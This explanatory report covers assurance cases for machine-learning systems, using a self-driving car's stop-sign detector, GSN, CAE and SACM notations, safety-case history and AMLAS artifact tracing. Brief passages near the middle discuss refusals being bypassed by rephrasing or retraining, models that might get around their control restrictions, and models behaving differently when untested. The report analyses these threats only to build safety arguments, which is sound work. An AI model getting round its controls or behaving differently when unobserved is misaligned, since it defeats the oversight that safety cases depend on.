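# Assurance cases and evidence artifacts for the safety, security and performance of machine-learning systems

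## Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets stated claims in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the top claim is about safety. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write such cases so that a regulator can decide whether to let them operate. More recently, developers have begun to write them for systems that contain machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data and nobody has fully specified it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a much-cited definition from a British defence standard, under which the argument must justify calling the system "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The application and environment matter because a component that suits a slow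 shuttle bus on a private campus may be unfit for a motorway, even with the same code.

### A road-sign detector

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car that has to obey traffic signs. A camera sends video frames to an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in each frame and then labels each box. The results go into a database of nearby objects, which the car's decision software uses when it brakes, accelerates or steers.

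The detector can go wrong in several ways. It can miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It can read a stop sign as a give-way sign. It can also recognise a sign correctly and put it in the wrong place: a car on a motorway that applies a sign meant for the exit road might stop dead on the main carriageway. For stop signs alone, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements:

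- The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a stop sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- It places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The first figure depends on how many missed signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps compared with a careful and competent human driver, and on how many stop signs the car will meet in those miles. Each sign appears in many frames, so the decision software has several chances to detect it. The distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. The paper lists these factors but does not give the calculation, so the numbers are best read as examples of what a requirement looks like.

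### The basic terms

A **claim** is a true-or-false statement about the system that the case is meant to justify, such as "The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position". A topic such as "Sign localisation" is not a claim, because it cannot be true or false.

**Evidence** is the recorded material that supports a claim, here a report of tests on images the developers kept out of training. An **artifact** is any recorded item that serves as evidence or supports it, such as a requirement, dataset, model file, test report or log.

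An **argument** is the reasoning for why the evidence or sub-claims support a claim. Some authors use the word for the whole connected series of claims, and others for a single step.

**Context** is the information that defines what a claim covers. The most important part is the **operating context**, meaning the environment, users and uses for which the developers make their claims. For the detector, Paterson and colleagues describe the environment by ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign, and obstruction of up to half of it, so a claim made for those ranges does not cover snow.

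An **assumption** is a statement that the case relies on but does not support. The detector's case assumes that the safety analysis of the whole car has found the right requirements. If it has not, the car can be dangerous even if the detector meets all three requirements.

### The same fragment in two notations

Authors used to write safety arguments as plain prose, and many still do. Two graphical notations are now common. Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British industry body, maintains it. In GSN a claim is a "goal", a step of reasoning is a "strategy" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". Set out as text, a fragment of the detector's case looks like this:

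```
G1  GOAL  The detector meets its safety requirements for stop signs
 |-- in context of  C1  CONTEXT     Operating environment description
 |-- in context of  A1  ASSUMPTION  The analysis of the car has found every
 |                                  stop-sign requirement on the detector
 |-- supported by   S1  STRATEGY    Argument over each requirement
      |-- G2  GOAL  It detects stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames
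      |    |-- Sn1  SOLUTION  Test report on the verification data
      |-- G3  GOAL  It reports false stop signs in under 1% of frames
      |             (undeveloped)
      |-- G4  GOAL  It places signs within 1.2 m of their true position
                    (undeveloped)
```

In a drawn diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context. A hollow diamond under G3 and G4 would show that their support is still missing. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also sets rules for wording and structure. A goal must be a full statement with a noun and a verb, while a solution is a noun phrase, because it only refers to evidence. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and everything beneath it, so C1 limits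 G2 as well as G1.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the safety consultancy Adelard and has fewer parts. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the argument node is optional, and contextual material goes into the text of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) summarises a recent development of CAE that adds a "side-claim", a statement of what else must hold for the sub-claims to prove the claim above them.

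```
CLAIM  The detector meets its safety requirements for stop signs
       (text: the operating environment, definitions of terms)
 |-- ARGUMENT  Argue by considering each requirement
      |-- SIDE-CLAIM  These three are all the stop-sign requirements
      |               on the detector (marked as an assumption)
      |-- CLAIM  It detects stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames
      |    |-- EVIDENCE  Test report on the verification data
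      |-- CLAIM  It reports false stop signs in under 1% of frames
      |-- CLAIM  It places signs within 1.2 m of their true position
```

The two versions have nearly the same content but place the assumption differently. In the GSN version, it sits beside the top goal, where a hurried reader may take it for background. In the CAE version, it is one of the premises, so readers can see that the top claim doesn't follow without it. An author can get the same effect in GSN by turning the assumption into a goal and supporting it.

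Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what evidence is from what it means. The test report might establish that the detector found stop signs in 96% of the verification frames. The claim in the case is about frames the car will meet on the road, so inferring it from this measurement requires further reasons, such as a close resemblance between the test images and those roads. An average over all frames could also hide one particular sign that the detector missed every time.

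Neither notation ensures that an argument is sound. SCSC states that a GSN diagram only documents what its author asserts. The diagram is useful because it lets a reviewer identify the specific step they do not believe.

### What SACM adds for software tools

Programs can make only limited use of a diagram drawn for people. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey that counted 32 tools supporting GSN. Most did not store the case as structured data, and those that did used their own formats, so a case built in one tool might not open in another.

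The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common data format meant to fix this. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards consortium, publishes it. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022), the argument model is meant for exchanging arguments between different vendors' tools. The elements of the fragment map to SACM as follows.

| In the fragment | GSN | CAE | SACM |
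|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its requirements | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Consider each requirement | Strategy | Argument | ArgumentReasoning |
| Test report | Solution | Evidence | ArtifactReference, linked to a recorded Artifact |
| Operating environment | Context | Text within the claim | AssertedContext link |
| The requirements are complete | Assumption | Claim marked as an assumption | Claim with the status "assumed" |

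The largest gain is in the third row. A GSN solution or a CAE evidence node names a report in ordinary words, while SACM can link to the file and record who produced it, when and by what technique. SACM also supports a controlled vocabulary, so that "stop sign" means the same thing throughout. It gives every claim a status, so G3 and G4 would be "needsSupport", and a claim overturned by counter-evidence is "defeated". A program can then list every claim that rests on a withdrawn test report, but it cannot determine whether the report was a good reason for the claim.

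Wei and colleagues are principal contributors to SACM and originators of GSN. Part of their comparison is out of date, because they listed counter-arguments among the things GSN could not express, and the 2021 edition of the GSN standard added a way to draw them. SACM is also still changing. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026.

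### Safety, security and performance

The detector can fail in three senses, and a case has to keep them apart.

A safety failure contributes to harm that nobody intended. For example, a car's detector misses a stop sign in fog, so the car does not slow down and hits another car in the junction.

In a security failure, someone causes the error on purpose. An attacker makes a small change to the stop sign or the camera image so that the detector classifies the sign as something else. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an input very close to a known one that the model classifies differently. The crash may look the same as the one in the fog, but different evidence would have been needed to rule it out, because an attacker looks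 for the rare input that random testing is likely to miss.

A performance failure is a shortfall against a measure of how well the detector does its task. If the detector misses a stop sign on a side street that the car is only driving past, its accuracy score drops, but nobody is in danger and the first safety requirement, which covers only signs on the planned path, is still met. A detector with an excellent average score may also do badly in the one kind of weather where a miss is most likely to kill someone. For this reason, Paterson and colleagues say that a safety claim makes sense only for a given system, role and environment. Dong and colleagues add that safety claims use the same statistics as reliability claims, but give the probability of only those failures that matter for safety, so somebody has to decide which failures those are before counting them.

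### The artifact hierarchy

The test report in the fragment depends on many other artifacts. An **artifact hierarchy** is the set of layered, versioned links from system-level claims down to the artifacts that support them. For the detector, it starts with the requirement that the car obey stop signs. The next layers are the three requirements on the detector, the same requirements restated in terms that engineers can measure on a model, the training and test datasets, the trained model, and the test results. Paterson and colleagues give each artifact a letter and print that letter on the GSN elements that depend on it, so a context box might hold an exact reference such as "System and architecture report 2.04".

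The version number matters because retraining the detector does not change the argument diagram. If the team retrains the model on Tuesday and the test report describes Monday's version, a reader can find the mismatch only by checking the links to the evidence.

### Where safety cases came from

In 1957 one of the plutonium piles at Windscale, in north-west England, burned for several hours. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts that Britain then gained its first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, around 1959, though the inspectorate at first had no authority over Windscale itself. Habli and colleagues date the industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965, when a new Nuclear Installations Act came in. The licences that Act requires have a standard condition that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson,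 2002, *Safety Cases*). In the early 1970s the inspectorate halted construction of the reactors at Hartlepool over the design of their boilers, and the redesign took nearly 18 months. The electricity utility wanted to avoid such late objections in future, which led to the practice of writing a preliminary safety report before construction starts.

Other industries followed, mostly after fatal accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and there was a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later. By 1984 British rules required manufacturers with major hazards to write safety reports. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their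 sell by date?*). The railways adopted the approach after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

This reflected a change in how regulators wrote rules. Prescriptive rules specify the precautions an operator must take. Wilkinson's example is a 1965 regulation that forbade the use of a power press after a change of tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Under goal-setting rules, the operator must achieve a specified result but can choose the method, because the operator knows the plant best and its technology may change faster than the rules. Someone must then show that the chosen method achieves the result, which is the purpose of the safety case. The guide to safety cases from ONR, Britain's current nuclear regulator, does not prescribe their content or level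 of detail.

The change was less clear-cut than the usual account suggests. Britain already had goal-setting factory law in the early 1900s, and Wilkinson credits the firmly enforced power-press rules with a sharp fall in accidents. Prescription also survived the change. Once the regulator accepts a case, the operator commits an offence by running the plant in any other way, so the operator has in effect written its own binding rules. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the idea looked sensible, with little firm evidence that it works. They also concede that a case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft found.

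Machine learning suits a goal-based approach because there is little to prescribe. Engineers can check conventional software against a detailed specification, but for a learned detector they have only a set of labelled images. Paterson and colleagues responded with AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a learned component and its safety case together. Researchers have since started to write safety cases for general-purpose AI models. Habli and colleagues note that these cases mostly address whether a model has dangerous capabilities, without considering a particular deployment, and so omit much of the context that older safety cases depend on.

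### The order of work

The team first states the top claim precisely so that they can choose evidence for it. They then trace the claim through the artifact hierarchy and record the **provenance** of each artifact, meaning where it came from and what has been done to it. Next, they test the links between the evidence and the claim. For a driving system, this includes checking whether the report describes the model installed in the car and whether a good score on the test images is a reason to expect safe behaviour at a junction.

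The **accountable owner** is the person or organisation that answers for the top claim and accepts the remaining risk. An **independent assessor**, who did not write the case and does not report to those who did, then reviews it and looks for **defeaters**, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. An example is a photograph of a snow-covered stop sign from the car's intended route. After approval, the owner has to maintain the case because roads, models and attackers all change. In practice the steps overlap, and after a failed test the team often has to revisit the requirements or collect more data.

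This is easiest when one organisation holds every artifact, but often a supplier trains the detector, another company hosts the data and a carmaker installs the result. The carmaker is then a **relying party**, one that must decide or act on a claim, including one made by someone else. Instead of the artifact itself, it may receive an **attestation**, a signed statement about an artifact or event that it can check for origin and alteration. Each company also controls its own **trust domain**, the keys, policies, records and controls that one authority can change without another's approval. A signature from the supplier's domain can show the carmaker that the test report is the one the supplier issued. The claim that the tests were good needs separate evidence.

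## Stating the top claim and the system it covers

"The road-sign detector is safe" is a claim because it is either true or false, but it is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which equipment it covers, where the car will drive, what counts as harm or how much risk is tolerable. The team has to decide these things before gathering evidence, because a test report that supports one reading of the claim may not support another.

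### The system boundary

A system boundary separates what the case treats as the system from what it treats as the environment. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes it as a border on a large diagram of causes and effects, usually with the parts the designer controls inside it.

Suppose the detector team draws this border around the neural network alone. It tests the network on clean images and hands it to the team that writes the decision software, which treats the database of nearby objects as correct. Neither team has considered what happens when the camera lens mists up, so nobody is responsible for that hazard. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US Department of Defense, describes a similar gap. Security testers check a robot's software for familiar flaws, and a safety board checks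 that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, although neither group examines whether a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously.

A boundary can also include too much. If the carmaker counts road signs as part of its system, it has to argue that no hedge will ever grow over a stop sign and that nobody will steal one, neither of which it can prevent. The signs belong in the environment, but the risk remains. The case still needs an assumption about how often signs are hidden or missing, and the car needs a way to handle this, such as a map of known junctions.

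Control is a good first guide to where the border goes, but responsibility matters too. The carmaker may have had no say in the design of a bought-in camera, yet it chose that camera and fitted it to the car. For the detector's claim, a sensible boundary encloses the camera, the detector software and the computer that runs it. The decision software and brakes stay outside, so a separate claim about the whole car must cover them. The first rewrite is therefore as follows (the release number, like the figures further on, is only an illustration):

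> Detector release 4.2, with the car's front camera and onboard computer, is safe.

### The operating context

Safety engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the environmental conditions in a system's operating context. According to Long, they usually consider harm from intended use but not from hostile use. The safety claim then doesn't cover a driver who meets a stop sign that a vandal has altered to fool the detector, so a security claim has to cover that case.

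The detector's description of its environment leaves out snow, so the claim can stay true even if the car misses every sign in a blizzard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an "envelope-constrained" claim. The team claims that the system is safe within validated limits and that it moves to a safe state when it leaves them, for example by stopping or handing over to a person. The evidence then has to include tests of whether the car detects snow. More generally, any claim that holds only in a certain context needs evidence that something enforces the limit.

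For a system built on a language model, the context includes the instructions in the prompt, the documents the model can retrieve, the tools it can use and the way people work with it. Lee and colleagues argue that these choices affect behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess the model's safety apart from them. An outside supplier may also update the model without notice. A usable context description therefore names the model version and its configuration as well as the users and the task. For the detector, a shorter description is enough:

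> Detector release 4.2, with the car's front camera and onboard computer, is safe on town roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in the conditions listed in version 3 of the context description.

### The acceptance criterion

The top claim also depends on what "safe" means. Kapusta and colleagues define harm as an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the outcome of a mission. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and risk combines the severity of a harmful event with its probability. Their standard top-level claim is that the system will do what it is meant to do "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life, as long as it stays within its stated scope. This wording allows for some risk because no system is free of it. The claim is a template, so each project also needs an **acceptance criterion**, a rule for deciding whether the remaining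 risk is low enough.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was or how many failures they would tolerate.

For the detector, the harm is a collision at a junction, and the hazard is the car entering the junction without stopping because the detector missed the sign. Suppose the accountable owner will tolerate one missed stop sign in 10,000 miles, and the car meets a stop sign every two miles on average. The limit is then one miss in 5,000 approaches.

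"Missed" needs a deadline as well. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 14 + 24 = 38 metres to stop. A sign that the detector first reports at 30 metres comes too late. With a small margin, the claim becomes:

> On town roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in the conditions listed in version 3 of the context description, detector release 4.2 uses the car's front camera and onboard computer to report each stop sign on the planned path before the car comes within 40 metres of it, with a position error of at most 1.2 metres. It fails to do so on no more than 1 approach in 5,000.

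A tester can now count failures, but deciding how many approaches are enough takes a statistical argument. The earlier requirement that the detector find stop signs in 95% of frames was too weak, because a detector could meet it while completely missing one sign in 20, which is 250 times the limit. False reports of stop signs, which might make the car brake on an open road, need a separate claim.

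### Kinds of claim and the evidence they need

The finished claim sets an absolute limit on a risk. Teams can also claim that a system is no worse than a baseline, that it lacks a dangerous capability, or that its design prevents a certain action. The table classifies these claims using the taxonomy Lee and colleagues drew from their review. In that taxonomy, a numerical threshold is part of the argument, so a result below the threshold can support more than one kind of claim.

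| Claim | Example | Type in Lee and colleagues' taxonomy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit on risk | The detector misses at most 1 stop sign in 5,000 approaches | Absolute claim, with a threshold-based argument | Test and field data, and a risk model that states its assumptions and uncertainty |
| No worse than a baseline | Release 4.2 misses no more stop signs than release 4.1 | Marginal claim, with a comparative argument | Controlled comparison on equivalent tasks, with a statistical test of the difference |
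| Capability below a threshold | A language model cannot give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon | Intrinsic capability-limited claim | Capability tests, attempts by expert attackers, analysis of the model's internal workings |
| Design constraint | The detector cannot send commands to the brakes | Control-based capability-limited claim | Inspection of the design, attempts to get around the control, formal proof where possible |

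An absolute limit is the most useful claim for someone who must accept the risk, but it is often the hardest to support. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the owner accepts a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 because the threshold is 0.25. The comparison means little until the owner establishes what the score measures. If the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be 0.30, the system hasn't met the criterion.

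A comparison avoids the need to estimate every risk, but it is only as good as its baseline. Lee and colleagues give the example of developers who infer that a new language model is acceptable because it does as well as widely used ones on safety benchmarks. That inference needs separate evidence that the older models were acceptable for the same use. Small losses can also accumulate if each detector release is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. Ten of them can add up to a large loss, so the team should compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release.

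A claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit it. Lee and colleagues put inability and refusal in the same category, which could mislead a reader judging the evidence. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and a user may get the answer by rephrasing the request or retraining the model. Tests of refusal support a claim about how the model behaves under the conditions tested, but not the much stronger claim that it could not cause serious harm however someone modified or used it.

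With a design constraint, much of the argument can be deductive. If the detector has no connection to the brakes, it cannot operate them. The developer's main task is then to show that the premise is true and will stay true. In Lee and colleagues' example of a dangerous model restricted by controls, the developer must also show that nobody will remove the restrictions or steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The constraint may also fail to remove the original hazard. A detector with no access to the brakes can still cause a crash if it omits a stop sign from the database that the decision software consults.

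### Whole-system claims and the BIG argument

The brake example is a reason to put the top claim at the level of the whole car. Habli and colleagues take this approach in their BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which has four connected parts:

- The **AI ethics argument** considers safety alongside values such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy, and justifies the trade-offs to the people they affect. For the car, one such trade-off is whether to keep street footage that would help engineers find missed signs but also shows passers-by.
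- The **AI system safety argument** covers the hazards of the system in use and the controls on them, including backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. The claim that the car stops at junctions belongs here.
- The **purpose-specific model argument** covers a model trained for one job, such as the sign detector. It justifies the datasets, the safety requirements on the model and the measures of success.
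- The **general-purpose model argument** covers a model whose developers did not have a particular final system in mind. It deals with the risks of specific capabilities and with the guardrails against them, using capability tests, independent audits and attacks by testers. The car would need this part if its maker added a general model that interprets images and text, which developers are already trying in self-driving vehicles.

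The main reason given for this structure is that models cause harm as parts of larger systems, which also contain ordinary software, hardware and people. One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. A clinician can identify a dangerous recommendation, such as a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. The engineers can then penalise the model for that recommendation during training. If the clinical and technical cases were separate documents, each could look complete without showing how the clinician's finding led to the change in training.

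Human oversight is another reason for the top claim to cover more than the model, because testing the model alone would not show whether staff will reject its bad advice. A case may rely on a doctor to do so, but Habli and colleagues point out that staff may not feel free to disagree with the machine.

A whole-system claim takes a lot of effort to support, since it needs evidence from people who may work for different organisations, and that effort must be repeated for each new use. The developer of a general-purpose model also has little basis for making such a claim before the model has customers.

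### Claims about a model before deployment

Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, often start from the model's capabilities. Habli and colleagues describe these cases as mostly concerned with misuse, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Their claim that the cases ignore any particular deployment is a little too broad. One of the works they cite for it, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), defines such a case as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context".

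Developers have good reasons to start early. They can't list every product that customers will build, and some capabilities would be dangerous in many of them. Harm can also occur before release. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives the example of thieves who steal a company's new algorithms and use them harmfully, even though the company has deployed nothing dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

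A training run has an operating context even without customers. It includes the company's computers, the staff who can access them, the network connections, and the tools the model can use during training. A developer can make a claim limited to that context, then make a new one for each deployment.

The two approaches can be combined by making the capability claim one part of the case for a product. The product's owner then has to check that the product's conditions match those under which the model was tested. For example, a finding that a model could not carry out a cyberattack when tested without internet access does not support a claim about a product that gives it a browser.

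### Long's objection

Long, a doctoral student among York's safety assurance researchers, doubts that these methods carry over to highly capable AI, because a system's boundary, its context and harm all become hard to define. Long argues that engineers who try to define them face open problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it reasons and pursues goals.

The system's boundary can be hard to define. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, a blog post about a security incident involving OpenAI's models, Autio (2026) asks whether "the agent" was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy together with its memory and tools, or a group of communicating copies. The choice affects what evidence is needed, because tests of single copies provide little evidence about a group whose members can share what they discover.

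The context is also hard to specify because, as Lee and colleagues observe, developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Harm is hard to specify too, because the usual definition of risk requires an event with a probability and a severity. It is hard to identify such an event if, for example, people slowly lose the ability to check an AI system's work.

The best available reply to this objection is in the BIG argument, although it was written before Long and not as a response. Habli and colleagues observe that a precise statement of a dangerous capability already implies a role for the model. For example, one Google DeepMind definition describes a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, compared with other means. Such a model serves roughly as a public source of knowledge or a search tool. Once the role is explicit,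 engineers can ask who the users are, what else they could consult and which harm is in question. They need a system boundary that suits the decision they are making, but they can set one without a theory of agency.

This reply works when the operator controls the boundary. The sign detector produces only boxes and labels and cannot acquire a new tool. A language model that can only search a fixed set of company documents is nearly as easy to bound. The reply is much weaker for a model that might get around its restrictions, because the boundary then depends on controls that must hold against the model. To show that they will, the developer must know what the model can do and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The developer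 of such a model can still state a precise top claim, but may be unable to support it adequately.

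## Tracing claims to requirements, datasets, models and test records

The road-sign detector has fixed inputs and outputs, so its makers have a fair chance of supporting a precise claim about it. To do so, they need a continuous record linking the hazard at the junction to a test of one particular model file. They produce this record as they build the detector by following the six stages of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out what the team must do at each stage. Paterson and colleagues revised the method in 2025.

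### The six stages

At each stage the team fills in an **argument pattern**, a reusable GSN diagram with placeholders in curly brackets. The first pattern begins with the claim "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The team replaces the placeholder with "The object detection component" and attaches the documents that define the requirements and the environment.

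The letters in the table are the 2025 paper's labels for the artifacts. The missing letters belong to the six blank patterns and the six completed arguments.

| Stage | Inputs | Output | Main claim of the pattern | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Vehicle safety requirements (A); descriptions of the environment (B), system (C) and component (D) | Safety requirements on the detector (E) | The detector meets E in the stated environment | Which vehicle hazard does each requirement control? |
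| 2. Requirements | B, C, E | Requirements measurable on a model (H); results of checking them (J) | H captures the intent of E, and the model meets H | Could a model meet H and still violate E? |
| 3. Data | H | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); development, internal test and verification data (N, O, P); generation log (Q); validation results (S) | The data is sufficient to develop and verify the model | Which conditions on the intended roads are missing from the data? |
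| 4. Learning | H, N, O | Model (V); development log (U); internal test results (X) | The way the team developed the model is sufficient | Why this model and not another that passed? |
| 5. Verification | H, P, V | Verification results (Z) and the justification for the tests (AA) | The model meets each requirement in H | Had the developers seen the verification data? |
| 6. Deployment | B, C, V; platform specification (EE) | Assumptions log (DD); platform validation report (FF); integration test plan and results (GG, HH) | The installed detector meets E | Did anyone test the version that runs in the car? |

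An assurance case that cites these letters should name the edition, because the last stage changed. FF stood for the integration test results in 2021 and now stands for the report on whether the car's computer matches the one the developers assumed.

The completed patterns form a single argument. Results from stage 5 support the claim that the model meets its requirements. The data and learning arguments add reasons to trust how the team produced the model, but they can't replace those results, because a detector trained on a good dataset can still perform poorly.

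### From a hazard to something measurable

Scoping starts from the hazard analysis of the whole car. The performance required of the detector depends on what else could catch a missed sign. If a map of junctions also warns the car, Hawkins and colleagues would allow a looser requirement on the detector. A reviewer should then check where the map came from, because a map built from the same detector's output would miss the same signs. A human driver can also count as a fallback, but the team must allow for people trusting automation too much.

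Stage 2 turns these requirements into quantities that engineers can measure on a model. At least one must concern performance and another robustness, meaning performance on inputs somewhat different from the training data. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because some errors are worse than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30.

Experts can review the translation, or the team can simulate a car whose detector meets the new requirements and check whether it stops in time. The simulation is most informative when the detector makes as many errors as the requirements allow.

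### Data as a specification

Because the labelled images stand in for a detailed specification, AMLAS has the team set requirements for four properties of the data:

- Relevance is how well the data matches the intended use. The worked example calls for images like those from the car's own camera, showing signs found on UK roads.
- Completeness is how well the data covers the operating context.
- Accuracy concerns the labels and measurements. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for reading retinal scans made 30% fewer errors once specialists settled disputed labels by discussion instead of majority vote.
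- Balance is the distribution of examples. A DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were male, although doctors would use it for women too.

A dataset usually cannot be complete. The detector's environment description has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations in a similar example with 43 types of sign and fewer weather features. They accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but the team must find the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

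In the worked example, the team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. A count of rainy images alone wouldn't reveal that none of them showed a damaged sign in the dark.

The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. A separate group collects the verification data and hides it from the developers. It looks for realistic ways to make the detector fail, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. If the developers saw those images, they could fix the particular failures without fixing the general weakness.

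### Learning, verification and deployment

Several candidate models may pass the internal tests, some missing fewer signs and others raising fewer false alarms. The development log has to record the reason for choosing one, and it should also cover any parts reused from earlier systems. In the worked example, training starts from a network built for an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar.

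Every measurable requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test or a mathematical proof. Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert to find how much simulated fog the detector can tolerate. DeepCert can prove that fog below a certain level won't change the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images and that model of fog, so someone still has to relate the level to weather on the road. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note that proving small changes in pixel values won't change a label is of little use in judging how the model copes with rain.

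Stage 6 covers the installed detector. The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used in training, and converting the model for that library reduces the precision of its weights. The converted model may perform worse, so the team must repeat the verification on the car's hardware. The team also needs monitors that flag when the detector is operating outside its tested conditions.

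### The detector's artifact hierarchy

Here is one branch of the resulting hierarchy, with invented version numbers. Similar branches would cover false reports (SR2), position errors (SR3) and robustness (MLR2).

```
HAZARD  The car enters a junction without stopping (hazard log 1.6)
 |-- A   The car obeys stop signs (vehicle requirements 2.1)
      |-- E   SR1: detects stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m
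           |-- H   MLR1: mean average precision of at least 0.90
           |    |    justified by J: expert review, simulation results
           |    |-- L   Data requirements 1.2
           |    |    |    justified by M: data justification report
           |    |    |-- P   Verification images 5.1
           |    |              justified by Q, S: generation log, data checks
           |    |-- V   Model release 4.2, file fingerprint 9c41...
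           |    |         justified by U, X: development log, internal tests
           |    |-- Z   Test record 117: model 9c41... on images 5.1,
           |              result for MLR1
           |              justified by AA: reasons for choosing these tests
           |-- HH  Integration record 31: converted model e07b... on the
                     car's computer, result for SR1
                     justified by FF: platform validation report
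```

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A usable test record lists the fingerprint of the model, the version of the images, the requirement under test, the test software and settings, the hardware, the date and the result. With these details, a reviewer can trace record 117 up to the hazard, or start from the hazard and find every test relevant to it.

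Even with every file in order, this branch fails because a detector can meet MLR1 without meeting SR1. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With several types of sign, engineers take the mean of their scores. Suppose a detector never reports a false sign but finds only 92% of the real ones. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, where the curve ends, so its average precision is 1 × 0.92 = 0.92. It passes MLR1, which requires 0.90, but fails SR1, which requires 95%.

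Raising the threshold to 0.95 wouldn't fix the link. Average precision summarises performance across every confidence setting the detector could use, but the car uses only one. The score also doesn't measure distance in metres. A reported box typically counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Suppose the car's software estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, and the box is 5% too small in both height and width. The overlap is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the box counts as correct. But for a sign 80 metres away, the estimated distance is 80 ÷ 0.95, or about 84 metres. The error is more than three times the 1.2 metres that SR3 allows.

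Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justifying and suggest calculating real distances from the development images. A simpler fix is to measure SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately, at the confidence setting the car will use. Developers can still use average precision to compare candidate models. Meeting the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 approaches would also require a stricter SR1.

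### Development artifacts and assurance artifacts

A **development artifact** is something the team needs in order to build or run the detector, such as the training images or the model file. An **assurance artifact** records why a development artifact is good enough for the claim. In the diagram, the lines marked "justified by" list the assurance artifacts. Some documents are both types of artifact. Internal test results, for example, help developers choose a model and also support the claim that the chosen model meets its requirements.

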